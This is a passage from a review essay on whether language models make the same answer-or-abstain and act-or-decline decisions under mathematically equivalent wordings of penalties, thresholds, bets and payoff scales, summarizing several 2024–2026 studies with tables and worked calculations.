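OLMo 3's abstention rates under points alone and under the original rule are close, at 58% and 62%, but many of its decisions could still have flipped, as in the 100-question example in the previous section. With rates of about 60% under both, anything from almost none to about 80% of its decisions could have changed. Moon reports abstention rates for the wordings, not how many decisions flipped.

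OLMo 3 may also be responsible for much of the difference in the averages. Across all 12 versions, abstention was 25 percentage points higher under paraphrase A than under paraphrase B. If the two earlier versions of OLMo 3 reacted as strongly as the released one, this family alone would account for about 23 of those points, and the other nine versions would hardly have reacted. The 25-point average would then be a poor description of every model in the study. The published figures don't show whether the earlier versions reacted that strongly.

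### Giving the model a phrase for abstaining

The line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain" changed average abstention the most. Moon tested it with and without the scoring rule, which separates their effects. The table gives abstention rates for the four released models and the average for all 12 versions, with the threshold at 0.75 when the scoring rule is included.

| Model | Neither | Rule only | "I abstain" line only | Both |
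|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 12% | 70% | 58% | 97% |
| Tulu 3 | 2% | 4% | 23% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 | 1% | 6% | 81% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 | 5% | 10% | 48% | 93% |
| Average of 12 versions | 4% | 20% | 54% | 91% |

Without any penalty, the line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%, almost the same as the 55% with permission to say "I don't know". Both prompts led to far more abstention than any of the four equivalent wordings, even though neither gives the model a reason to think that mistakes are penalized.

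When Moon added the rule to the line, Tulu 3's abstention still rose from 23% of the questions to 76%. But the threshold in the rule made little difference. With the line in place, average abstention was 93% at a threshold of 0.5, 91% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.9, whereas the adjusted ratings described above would give 54%, 83% and 96%. The models seem to have reacted to being given a rule about abstaining without adjusting to what it required.

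A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is following a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the fixed reply format brought the average abstention rate to 91%, much closer to the 83% from the adjusted ratings than any of the four equivalent wordings did. But at a threshold of 0.5, the models answered only 7% of questions in the same format, when they should have answered almost half.

Besides these 12 versions, Moon tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the line raised abstention in all of them at a threshold of 0.75. The increase varied a lot. Abstention rose from 6% to 91% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 67% to 80% in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1. Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Granite-3.3-8B stayed below 50% even with the line, so naming the reply doesn't always lead to near-total abstention.

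### Rewarding abstention or penalizing mistakes

An experimenter can also change the form of a penalty by moving payoffs between outcomes. Write the payoffs as (G, L, A), for the gain from a right answer, the loss from a wrong one and the payoff for abstaining. The threshold is (A + L)/(G + L), which equals 0.75 for both (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5). The first prompt deducts three points for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, while the second deducts one point and gives half a point for "I don't know". An agent that maximizes its expected payoff would make the same decisions under both, but a model that gave more weight to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty would abstain more under (1, 1, 0.5).

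Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both payoffs in *I-CALM*, a method of prompting a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The prompt contains the payoffs, a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, and five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The standard payoffs are (1, 1, 0.4), with a threshold of 0.7. If the model says "I don't know", it must still give its best guess, so the researchers can check whether the withheld answer was right.

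They found that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the other two payoffs. Some of this difference is expected, because even a model that followed the payoffs perfectly would respond more to a change in the abstention reward than to an equal change in the penalty. Starting from (1, 1, 0.4), adding 0.1 to the abstention reward raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to 0.71. The penalty would have to rise by 0.4 to bring the threshold to 0.75.

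Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, where this explanation fails. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that GPT-5 mini gave and withheld.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | about 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | about 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | about 69% |
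| +1 | −1 | +40 | none: never answer | about 43% |

When the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Instead, it answered as often as before, and 42.5% of its answers were wrong. This fits with Moon's account of RiskEval, another test from 2026, in which abstention barely changed as penalties rose. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a much larger effect. Abstaining then scored more than a right answer, so GPT-5 mini should never have answered, but it still answered more than four questions in ten.

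These results suggest that (1, 1, 0.5) would lead to more abstention than (1, 3, 0), at least in GPT-5 mini, but this prediction is based on how the model reacted when the threshold changed. Testing it requires prompts with different payoffs and the same threshold. Zong and colleagues used two such pairs. They kept the value of a right answer at 1 and combined penalties of 0 and 1 with abstention rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The payoffs (1, 0, 0.6) and (1, 1, 0.2) both have a threshold of 0.6, while (1, 0, 0.8) and (1, 1, 0.6) both have a threshold of 0.8.

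Their main analysis instead compares no penalty with a penalty of 1 at the same reward. At a reward of 0.6, adding the penalty raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, so a rational agent should abstain more. GPT-5 mini did, both at this reward and at all the other rewards. Adding the penalty therefore affected its decisions, even though raising it from 1 to 100 did not.

In one check, Zong and colleagues compared equivalent payoffs by multiplying all three by the same number, which doesn't change the threshold for answering. The model's performance stayed nearly the same. This is limited evidence for wording invariance, because rescaling changes only the numbers in the sentence, and overall performance can stay steady even when the model switches between answering and abstaining on individual questions.

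Moon's results appear to conflict with the strong effect of the reward. The partial-credit rule sets the reward for abstaining equal to the threshold, so both rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Yet abstention barely changed, and it even fell slightly without the "I abstain" line. Moon suggests that the two findings are compatible if whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The jump at a reward of 40 shows that the amount can also matter, but only at a value that no ordinary scoring rule would use.

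Other parts of the I-CALM prompt had effects as large as those of the payoffs. With the payoffs fixed at (1, 1, 0.4), GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under the full prompt, 68% without the five principles, and 25% without the request for a confidence. These prompts may not call for the same decisions, since a principle about being responsible for one's words could reasonably make a wrong answer seem worse than the stated 1 point, and a request for a confidence might prompt the model to assess its answer more carefully. If a points wording asks for a confidence and a partial-credit wording doesn't, a difference of 31 percentage points in how often the model answers could have nothing to do with the scoring.

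The prompt also contains an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly doesn't know. The model can follow this instruction without considering the payoffs, which may be one reason why a penalty of 100 made no difference. In a separate test with that instruction but no payoffs or request for confidence, GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of the questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 30%, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on 99.8%. Abstaining may also have seemed to have less of a downside than usual, since the model gave its best guess anyway.

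### The same scores with a different instruction

The comparisons so far usually change both the wording of the scores and the instruction about when to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, kept the scores fixed and changed only the instruction. They removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so the models had to pick a wrong option or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt listed 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.2 for answering.

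One version of the prompt said only that abstaining was allowed and asked the model to maximize its expected score. Another said "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", and a third said "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". The table shows how often each model abstained on the questions it had answered correctly all three times when the right option was available.

| Model | Maximize score | If unsure | If none is correct |
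|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76.6% | 79.2% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.9% | 51.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 24.3% | 35.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 68.8% | 67.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.3% | 77.2% | 86.4% |

Mentioning that there might be no correct option raised abstention in every model, by 8 to 30 percentage points compared with the request to maximize the score. Kim and Jung ran each prompt three times, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points, much smaller than these increases. Telling the models to abstain if unsure raised abstention in three of them and lowered it in the other three.

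The three instructions are not equivalent wordings of a penalty. At a threshold of 0.2, a model that gives an option a 30% chance of being right is unsure, but it would still maximize its expected score by choosing that option. The sentence about no choice being correct raises a possibility that the model may not have considered, which could lower the probability it gives to all the other options. A model that abstains more often for this reason is responding sensibly to a hint about the question.

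Kim and Jung also changed the penalty, to 0.5 and to 2, while keeping the instruction about no correct option. No model's abstention rate varied by more than 1.5 points across the three penalties. A rational agent's rate would also be steady here, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the penalty. The thresholds were 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33, and a model that has worked out the answer and sees that it isn't listed should have a credence near 0 in every option, so it should abstain at all three. The models' mistake was to choose an option at all, which they did on 9% to 47% of these questions, depending on the model and the penalty. Testing whether they adjust to the penalty would require questions on which their credence falls between the thresholds, and removing the right answer leaves few of those.

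## Do models decide alike under a threshold, a bet and a ratio of costs?

Capable models mostly decide alike under all three wordings, and weaker ones often don't. The main evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who had models read about a case, such as a patient, and decide whether to act on a claim about it, such as that the patient has chronic kidney disease. The models don't come up with the claim themselves, and it stays the same under every wording, so a decision can't flip because the answer changed, as it could in Moon's tests.

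Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the kidney cases, the model reads a patient profile from a US national health survey and decides whether to screen the patient. In the Werewolf cases, it reads a transcript of a game between language models and makes decisions such as whether to vote out a certain player, which makes sense if that player is a werewolf. In the third domain, it reads about two conditions of a social-science survey experiment. Its decisions, such as which condition to prioritize for a follow-up, depend on whether the first condition had the higher average result.

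Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, one as a number between 0 and 1, one on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges of probability. Another asked for a decision without stating a penalty. The other 12 stated a penalty, using each of three wordings at four thresholds.

### Three descriptions of one screening decision

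In the kidney domain, the threshold wording is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least t. In the bet wording, accepting the bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not, while declining scores 0. The cost wording sets the cost of missing a case at r times the cost of a false alarm (screening a healthy patient). The three are equivalent when t = 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

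The table shows the case r = 4, with a threshold of 20%, for an agent whose credence that the patient is ill is 0.25 or 0.15.

| Wording | At a credence of 0.25 | At a credence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: screen if the probability is at least 20% | 0.25 is above 0.20, so screen | 0.15 is below 0.20, so don't screen |
| Bet: gain 4 points or lose 1 | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so accept | 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25, so decline |
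| Costs: a missed case costs 4, a false alarm 1 | Expected cost is 0.75 for screening and 1.00 for not screening, so screen | Expected cost is 0.85 for screening and 0.60 for not screening, so don't screen |

The prompts still differ in more than the arithmetic. Under the threshold and cost wordings, the model decides whether to screen someone, while under the bet wording it recommends for or against a bet on whether that person is ill. A model might treat screening as cheap and harmless for a 70-year-old and tend to choose it regardless of the stated penalty, but this would give it no reason to recommend the bet.

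At a credence of exactly 20%, the threshold wording calls for screening, while the other wordings leave the choice open. Each wording also has only one version in each domain, so a difference in decisions between wordings could come from the phrasing of a particular sentence.

### One hidden belief behind 16 replies

Smolin and Wilder don't report how many decisions flip. They fit a statistical model, which assumes that all 16 replies about a case depend on a single number, z, the language model's credence that the claim is true. They estimate z from the replies because they can't observe it directly.

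The equation that links z to a decision uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)). It is 0 when z is one half, negative below that and positive above. For z = 0.2 the odds are 0.25, and the logit is about −1.39. For each decision prompt, the statistical model assumes that

logit Pr(act) = a + b × logit(z)

where Pr(act) is the probability that the language model acts, for instance by screening the patient or accepting the bet. The slope b must be positive, so a higher credence always makes acting more likely. Each prompt has its own a and b.

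The fitted threshold is the credence at which the model acts half the time. Since the logit of one half is 0, this is the credence z for which logit(z) = −a/b. If a is 4.16 and b is 3, then −a/b is −1.39, and the threshold is 0.2. A model with these values would act 83% of the time at a credence of 0.3 and 8% of the time at 0.1. If a were 1.39 and b were 1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but the model would act 63% of the time at 0.3 and 31% of the time at 0.1, so its choices would change much less sharply with credence.

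Decisions alone can't determine the scale of z. A model with a credence of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2 behaves just like one with a credence of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.4. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that the probability a model states for a case equals z on average, with some scatter. If a model overstates all its probabilities, its fitted thresholds will also be too high. But if it has the same threshold under two wordings, the fitted thresholds should still match.

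The researchers estimated a, b and the other quantities from about 80% of the cases and tested predictions on the rest, up to 100 per domain. In one test, they estimated z from the three replies about probability and used it to predict all 13 decisions. In another, they predicted the probabilities from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models were more likely to act at higher values of z, but the relationship was loose.

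A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other replies together, and for the best models it gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number for each case, but it barely improved predictions for any model in any domain. A second number should have helped if the bets had depended on something that varied from case to case independently of credence.

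But these tests don't show that a model makes the same decisions under each wording. Because each prompt has its own a and b, a model with a threshold of 0.2 for screening and 0.4 for betting would be just as easy to predict as one with a threshold of 0.2 for both.

### Predicting one wording from the other two

To test for agreement between wordings, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate values of a and b with two values, c and d, that all the wordings share:

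logit Pr(act) = c + d × (logit(z) − logit(t))

Here t is the threshold that the prompt implies. The researchers estimated c and d from decisions under two of the wordings, then used the statistical model to predict decisions under the third. For example, they predicted decisions under bets using only estimates from thresholds and costs.

Suppose a language model acts when its credence is above 0.2 under the threshold and cost wordings, but accepts the matching bet only when its credence is above 0.4. At a credence of 0.3, the equation predicts that the model will accept the bet, but the model declines. The same error occurs in most cases with a credence between 0.2 and 0.4, so the equation predicts bets much less accurately than it would if the wording made no difference.

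Predictions of the most capable models' decisions under the third wording were accurate, with R² values of about 0.6 to 0.8. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than using each prompt's average rate of acting. If a model acted in half of the cases and every prediction were a yes or no, an R² of 0.6 would mean that 10% of the predictions were wrong, and 0.8 would mean 5%. The weaker models were much harder to predict under a new wording than under one the researchers had already fitted a curve to.

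For the most capable models, prediction accuracy stayed in roughly the same range when the researchers estimated c and d in two domains and predicted decisions in the third, even when the wording was also new. Some of the remaining error is probably random variation, which the researchers couldn't subtract because they collected only one reply per prompt.

This test detects disagreement between wordings, but a model can pass it without following the stated penalty. For example, a model might always require twice the odds it should. At a threshold of 20%, it should answer once the odds reach 1 to 4, but it answers only once they reach 1 to 2, a credence of one third. If it does this under all three wordings, its decisions agree, and the shared value c accounts for its caution.

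The fitted thresholds for each prompt also show whether a model follows the instructions. Smolin and Wilder plot them for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were closest to the stated ones and differed little between wordings. The weaker models' thresholds differed systematically between wordings. They were often higher for bets, so a model could screen a patient yet decline an equivalent bet that the patient was ill.

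Strong models aren't always this steady. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a sure number of tokens or a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, with equal chances. The tokens had no stated use. The researchers found the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble, then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, for example by changing "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times". Setting aside the most extreme fifth of the results, the switching point hardly moved for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it varied by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so a higher number means less stability.)

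### Why a model might hold back from a bet

Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether these wording effects are irrational, and they note that risk aversion could explain different behaviour when betting. For example, if gaining 4 points is only 3 times as good to a cautious agent as losing 1 point is bad, its threshold for the bet is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, instead of 20%.

Risk aversion would have the opposite effect under the cost wording, where the largest possible loss comes from not screening. If the agent treats a cost of 4 as 6 times as bad as a cost of 1, its threshold for screening falls to 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. If "cost" already means how bad an outcome is overall, the threshold stays at 20%. So a risk-averse agent should need more than 20% certainty to bet and 20% or less to screen. Risk aversion wouldn't explain a model that needed 30% for both.

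The odds may also affect the model's credence. People who offer a 19-to-1 payout usually think the event is unlikely, and a model might take the offer as a hint. A model that stated a probability of 8% before seeing the bet could lower it to 4% and decline, which would make its fitted threshold for bets too high. The threshold and cost wordings give less of a hint, since a doctor could have many reasons for setting a low threshold.

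### From screening to abstention

The models in Smolin and Wilder's study choose between two actions, neither of which is a refusal to answer. Declining to screen someone is an ordinary medical decision, so models may be less reluctant to do it than they might be to say "I don't know". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that could abstain. They mostly kept answering when the penalty for mistakes was high, and they lost many more points than they would have by using their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. A model might therefore decide consistently about patients and bets and still respond poorly to a penalty for wrong answers.

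The thresholds, which run from 5% to 33%, are also much lower than the 50% to 90% usually used in tests of abstention. At such low thresholds, acting is often right even though the claim is probably false. But not acting can require high certainty. At a threshold of 20%, leaving a patient unscreened makes sense only if the model is more than 80% sure that the patient is healthy. None of the kidney prompts states the rule that way, and models may handle a rule about being 80% sure differently from a rule about a 20% risk.

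The low thresholds suit the kidney cases better than Werewolf. In the test cases, 18% of the patients had kidney disease, whereas 48% of the players in question were werewolves. If a model gives most players about a one-half chance of being werewolves, it should act at all four thresholds. Its decisions could then agree across wordings because its credences were not close to any threshold.

All the prompts also told the model to reason before choosing, so it could work out that a bet of 4 to 1 implies a threshold of 20%. A model that has to reply at once may depend more on the wording. Mikaelson and colleagues found a sign of this in older OpenAI models, which came closer to maximizing the expected payoff when they explained their reasoning than when they gave only an answer. They suggest that newer models are more consistent because they increasingly calculate expected values, and a calculation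 gives the same result whatever the wording.

Reasoning can also make decisions less consistent, because the model reasons anew under each prompt and may judge the same patient differently. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Some disagreement between wordings may therefore come from differences in reasoning that would have arisen even if the wording had stayed the same.

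An experimenter could reduce this problem by generating the reasoning once and placing it before every wording. Smolin and Wilder placed the same reasoning before all 16 prompts in a further experiment. This generally made it easier to predict decisions from stated probabilities, and stated probabilities from decisions, but they didn't use it to compare thresholds, bets and costs.

### Do bets agree with stated probabilities?

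Another way to compare wordings is to ask a model for a probability and then check whether its bets are consistent with it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*.

In the first test, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the probability of heads at either 25% or 75%. At 25%, a bet that pays $1 on heads costs 25 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, so a bettor maximizing expected money should put the whole $100 on heads. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, though some bet the wrong amount. Gemma 2 9B sometimes chose the wrong side.

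For the main test, the researchers used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' knowledge cutoff. They measured confidence in two ways. They asked the model to state a probability, and they also asked it to reply "T" or "F" on whether the event would happen and used the probability it gave to each letter. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet, reminding it to bet in line with its beliefs.

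The models' bets often contradicted their own confidence. No model's bets matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the bets of strong models such as GPT-4o went against their stated or measured confidence more than half the time. But the models mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues ran the test twice, once with every dollar equally valuable and once with each extra dollar worth less than the last.

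A model could get this result by betting on whichever outcome it assigns the higher probability, regardless of the price. Suppose it gives an event a 60% chance and the market price implies 80%. A bet on the event is too expensive, so the model should bet against it, even though the event will probably happen. The coin test can't detect this mistake, since heads and tails are equally likely.

The market's probability is also evidence about the event. A model that moved from 60% to 70% in response should still bet against the event, because 70% is below the market's 80%. But a model that adopted the market's 80% would have no reason to prefer either side, so its bet could disagree with the confidence it had stated earlier without being a mistake. Smolin and Wilder's bets involve no market forecast, which makes them a cleaner test of the effect of wording.

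Pal and colleagues think the inconsistency comes partly from how confidence is measured, and that the models may also lack a fixed confidence to measure. They found little sign that better-calibrated models, whose stated probabilities more closely match how often they are right, bet more consistently. This evidence is weak because it covers only seven models.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to abstention, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. The prompt gave no numerical threshold, so the researchers checked only whether the models searched more often when their confidence was lower. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and Mistral Small showed almost no relationship when it stated its confidence in words.

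Older models may also have had trouble with betting odds themselves. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models for fair odds on their own answers to questions about causes. Only GPT-4o's odds were significantly associated with its confidence scores. Even GPT-4o seemed to misunderstand the task, since it gave odds of 1 to 1 in 81% of its replies to a shorter prompt that simply asked for the odds.

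### Changing the unit or the size of the stakes

A penalty could also change from 3 points to $300, or to a stated harm to a patient, while everything else stays the same. No published test seems to change only the unit and measure whether models answer or abstain. Zong and colleagues checked the size of the payoffs and found that multiplying them all by the same number made little difference to overall performance. Other evidence comes from gambles and games.

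Mikaelson and colleagues had the model choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the payoffs from $5 or $15 in the smallest gamble to $5 million or $15 million in the largest. The sure amount resembles partial credit for abstaining, except that here the prompt states the odds of the gamble.

An agent that maximizes expected money would value each gamble at its average payoff. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of that value at every size. The four stronger models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the smallest gamble at its average payoff and the largest at about 8% less. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued the smallest gamble at about 5% below its average payoff and the largest at about 15% below. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap grew from 10% to 24%, so it would have given up the largest gamble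 for a sure $7.6 million.

This caution may be reasonable, since a second $5 million is worth less to most people than the first. But it means these models may treat a rule that pays $100 for a right answer and takes $300 for a wrong one differently from a rule that pays $1 million and takes $3 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions barely changed when prompts about tokens were reworded, but it became more cautious with larger sums of money.

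The same researchers came closest to changing the unit when they gave the tokens a use. The gamble was still in tokens, but they told the model that its final total would determine how many extra GPU cores it or another AI would receive, how strongly someone would steer that system towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person would get, at $10 per token. Eight of the nine models reacted to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious. When the tokens were worth money to a person, the sure amount that Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept instead of a gamble worth about 10 tokens on average fell by 0.67 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 5 it fell by 0.25 tokens, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it didn't change. The tokens had no stated use before, so this test added a consequence as well as changing the unit and can't show the effect of the unit alone.

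*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) more strongly challenges the idea that scale doesn't matter. The researchers had five commercial models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players tried to keep their total penalty low over ten rounds. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied them all by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. None of these factors changes which strategy is best for a player who cares only about the penalties.

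The models' willingness to cooperate still changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models. The prompts also told a story about a criminal interrogation and included a line such as "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". As Han and colleagues point out, the story and the line stay the same when the penalties grow, so a player that took them into account could have a reason to change its behaviour. The story and the line might influence such a player more when the penalties were fractions of a point.

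But some of the results are hard to explain this way. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line than under the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the opposite. This matters for tests of abstention too, because the rescaled form of a penalty uses fractions of a point. If fractions affect decisions to abstain as they affected cooperation, a model could answer a question when a mistake loses 3 points and decline it when a mistake loses 0.75, even though the threshold is the same.

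## Where between belief and choice does the wording act?

Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question under a percentage wording and declines it under an equivalent points wording, and repeated runs rule out chance. The wording has changed the decision, but could have done so at any of four steps: forming a credence, working out the threshold, comparing the two, or writing the reply. A language model may not carry out these steps separately, or at all, but they are a useful way to divide the problem because an effect at each step would leave different evidence.

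| Step | Example of an effect of wording | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Form a credence | The mention of a $300 loss makes the model less sure of the date | The model states different probabilities under the two wordings, but its decisions agree once every prompt supplies the same probability |
| Work out the threshold | The model arrives at 0.75 from a percentage and 0.6 from the points | Decisions still differ when the prompts supply the probability, but agree once they also state the threshold |
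| Compare the two | The model calculates under one wording and goes by a general impression under the other | Decisions depend less sharply on the probability under one wording, even when the prompts state both numbers |
| Reply | The model says "I don't know" more readily than "I abstain" | Abstention differs even without a penalty, but not when the reply options are the same |

The main way to test whether the wording affects belief or choice is to state the probability in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to judge it. Suppose the prompt states that the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the model's decisions still vary with the wording, an unstable belief about the question can't be the whole cause. If the decisions no longer vary, the result would be harder to interpret. The stated number might have replaced an unstable belief, or it might have led the model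 to calculate the expected score.

Where a prompt can't sensibly supply the probability, a researcher can compare a model's decisions with its own estimates. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* does this for emergency triage. A model's estimates for a set of patients give a curve showing how many real emergencies it would catch at each rate of false alarms. The researchers state the penalty either as costs or as an equivalent threshold, and check whether the decisions move along this curve as intended. A wording that changed only the threshold would move the decisions to another point on the curve, while one that made the model less consistent in comparing its credence with the threshold would tend to push them below it. The method can't distinguish a lower threshold from a higher credence in every case, because both would move the decisions along the curve in the same direction.

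### Moon's test with a supplied probability

In an experiment with 50 questions, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct. Each prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, and stated this probability in a sentence, using one of seven values between 20% and 95%. The prompt then gave the partial-credit rule from *Nature*, with a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and asked the model to choose between two lettered options, giving that answer or abstaining. Moon recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter for giving the answer.

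This leaves the model little to work out, since the prompt contains both the probability and the threshold. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.75 and abstain when it is 0.9.

Moon summarizes the results in a responsiveness score, which compares thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model that follows the rule answers at the lower threshold and abstains at the higher one. At both thresholds, it abstains at 20% and 40% and answers at 95%. The score is the average drop in the chance of answering, from the lower threshold to the higher, across the four probabilities where the decision should change, minus the average drop across the three where it shouldn't. A model scores 1 if it follows the threshold exactly and 0 if it ignores it. A model that becomes 10 percentage points less likely to answer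 at every stated probability also scores 0, because the subtraction removes a general shift towards caution.

The 12 small checkpoints scored 0.037 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.039. This is very low, even for a score that penalizes gradual responses. A model with the right thresholds would score 0.22 if its choices changed gradually around them, with a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale.

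The table gives the results for the four released models. Here the fitted thresholds refer to the stated probability. The weight shows how much each model's decisions depended on the stated probability rather than its own estimate.

| Model | Fitted thresholds when the rule sets 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | Weight on the stated probability | Score with the question | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
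| OLMo 3 | 0.55 / 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.093 | 0.155 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.11 / 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.053 | 0.479 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.18 / 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.40 / 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.177 |

OLMo 3's fitted threshold moved in the right direction but far too little, rising by 0.13 when the rule's threshold rose by 0.40. According to the fitted curves, its chance of giving an answer with a stated probability of 80% fell from about 76% to 64%, when it should have fallen from 100% to 0%. Tulu 3 was more likely than not to give the answer even at a stated probability of 20%, and its fitted threshold fell as the rule became stricter. OLMo 2 barely reacted to the stated probability, so its fitted thresholds mean little. At a threshold of 0.75, raising the stated probability from 20% to 95% increased its chance of giving the answer only from about 49% to 58%.

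### When a model keeps its own belief

The test works as intended only if the model accepts the probability in the prompt, but some models also weighed their own belief. Moon used each model's rating of its own answer to estimate how much that rating and the stated probability each contributed to the decision. In the table, a weight of 1 means the model used only the stated probability, and 0.5 means it gave the two equal weight.

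Suppose the prompt gives an answer a 60% chance of being right, but the model's own estimate is 95%. If the model weighs both equally on the log-odds scale, it acts as if the chance were 84%. At a threshold of 0.75 it answers, although it should abstain based on the stated probability. It has applied the threshold correctly, but to 84% instead of 60%. The test therefore doesn't remove the model's belief from the decision for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave the stated probability and their own belief roughly equal weight. It comes much closer to doing so for OLMo 3, which relied mostly on the stated probability and still hardly adjusted to the threshold. Moon considers this consistent with a failure to apply the threshold, but notes that the test can't exclude other causes.

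Moon also ran a version without a question, telling the model only that it was taking a quiz and had a candidate answer, which left it nothing to form its own belief about. The average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. These checkpoints could therefore use a threshold to some extent without a question. OLMo 2 stayed close to 0, so its failure doesn't depend on a competing belief. Each combination of probability and threshold was tested with a single prompt, so these figures could partly reflect the prompt's exact wording.

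The test varies the threshold but not the wording, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording. But these small models barely adjust to a threshold stated as a percentage, so when they abstain at different rates under equivalent wordings, they probably aren't carefully calculating different thresholds. They are more plausibly reacting to the phrases in the prompt.

Some larger open models did better at comparing a supplied probability with the threshold, but this didn't carry over to ordinary questions, where they had to judge their own answers. On 20 questions with a supplied probability, the score was 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. On ordinary questions, when the prompt limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

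This could happen if the models were nearly certain of every answer, since a credence of 0.95 is above all three thresholds. Qwen3-14B did state a confidence of at least 90% in 87% of its answers. But at a threshold of 0.75, it abstained on 66% of the questions, while a model acting on those stated confidences would have abstained on at most 13%. Moon asked for the confidence in a separate conversation where the model had to answer, so its credence might have been lower when it was free to abstain. If it wasn't, the model's decisions depended on something other than its stated confidence.

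### The same payoffs with and without a question

An earlier experiment, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between questions and bare numbers. It gave models multiple-choice questions, listed the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked them to score as high as possible. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because one condition makes the model's belief irrelevant.

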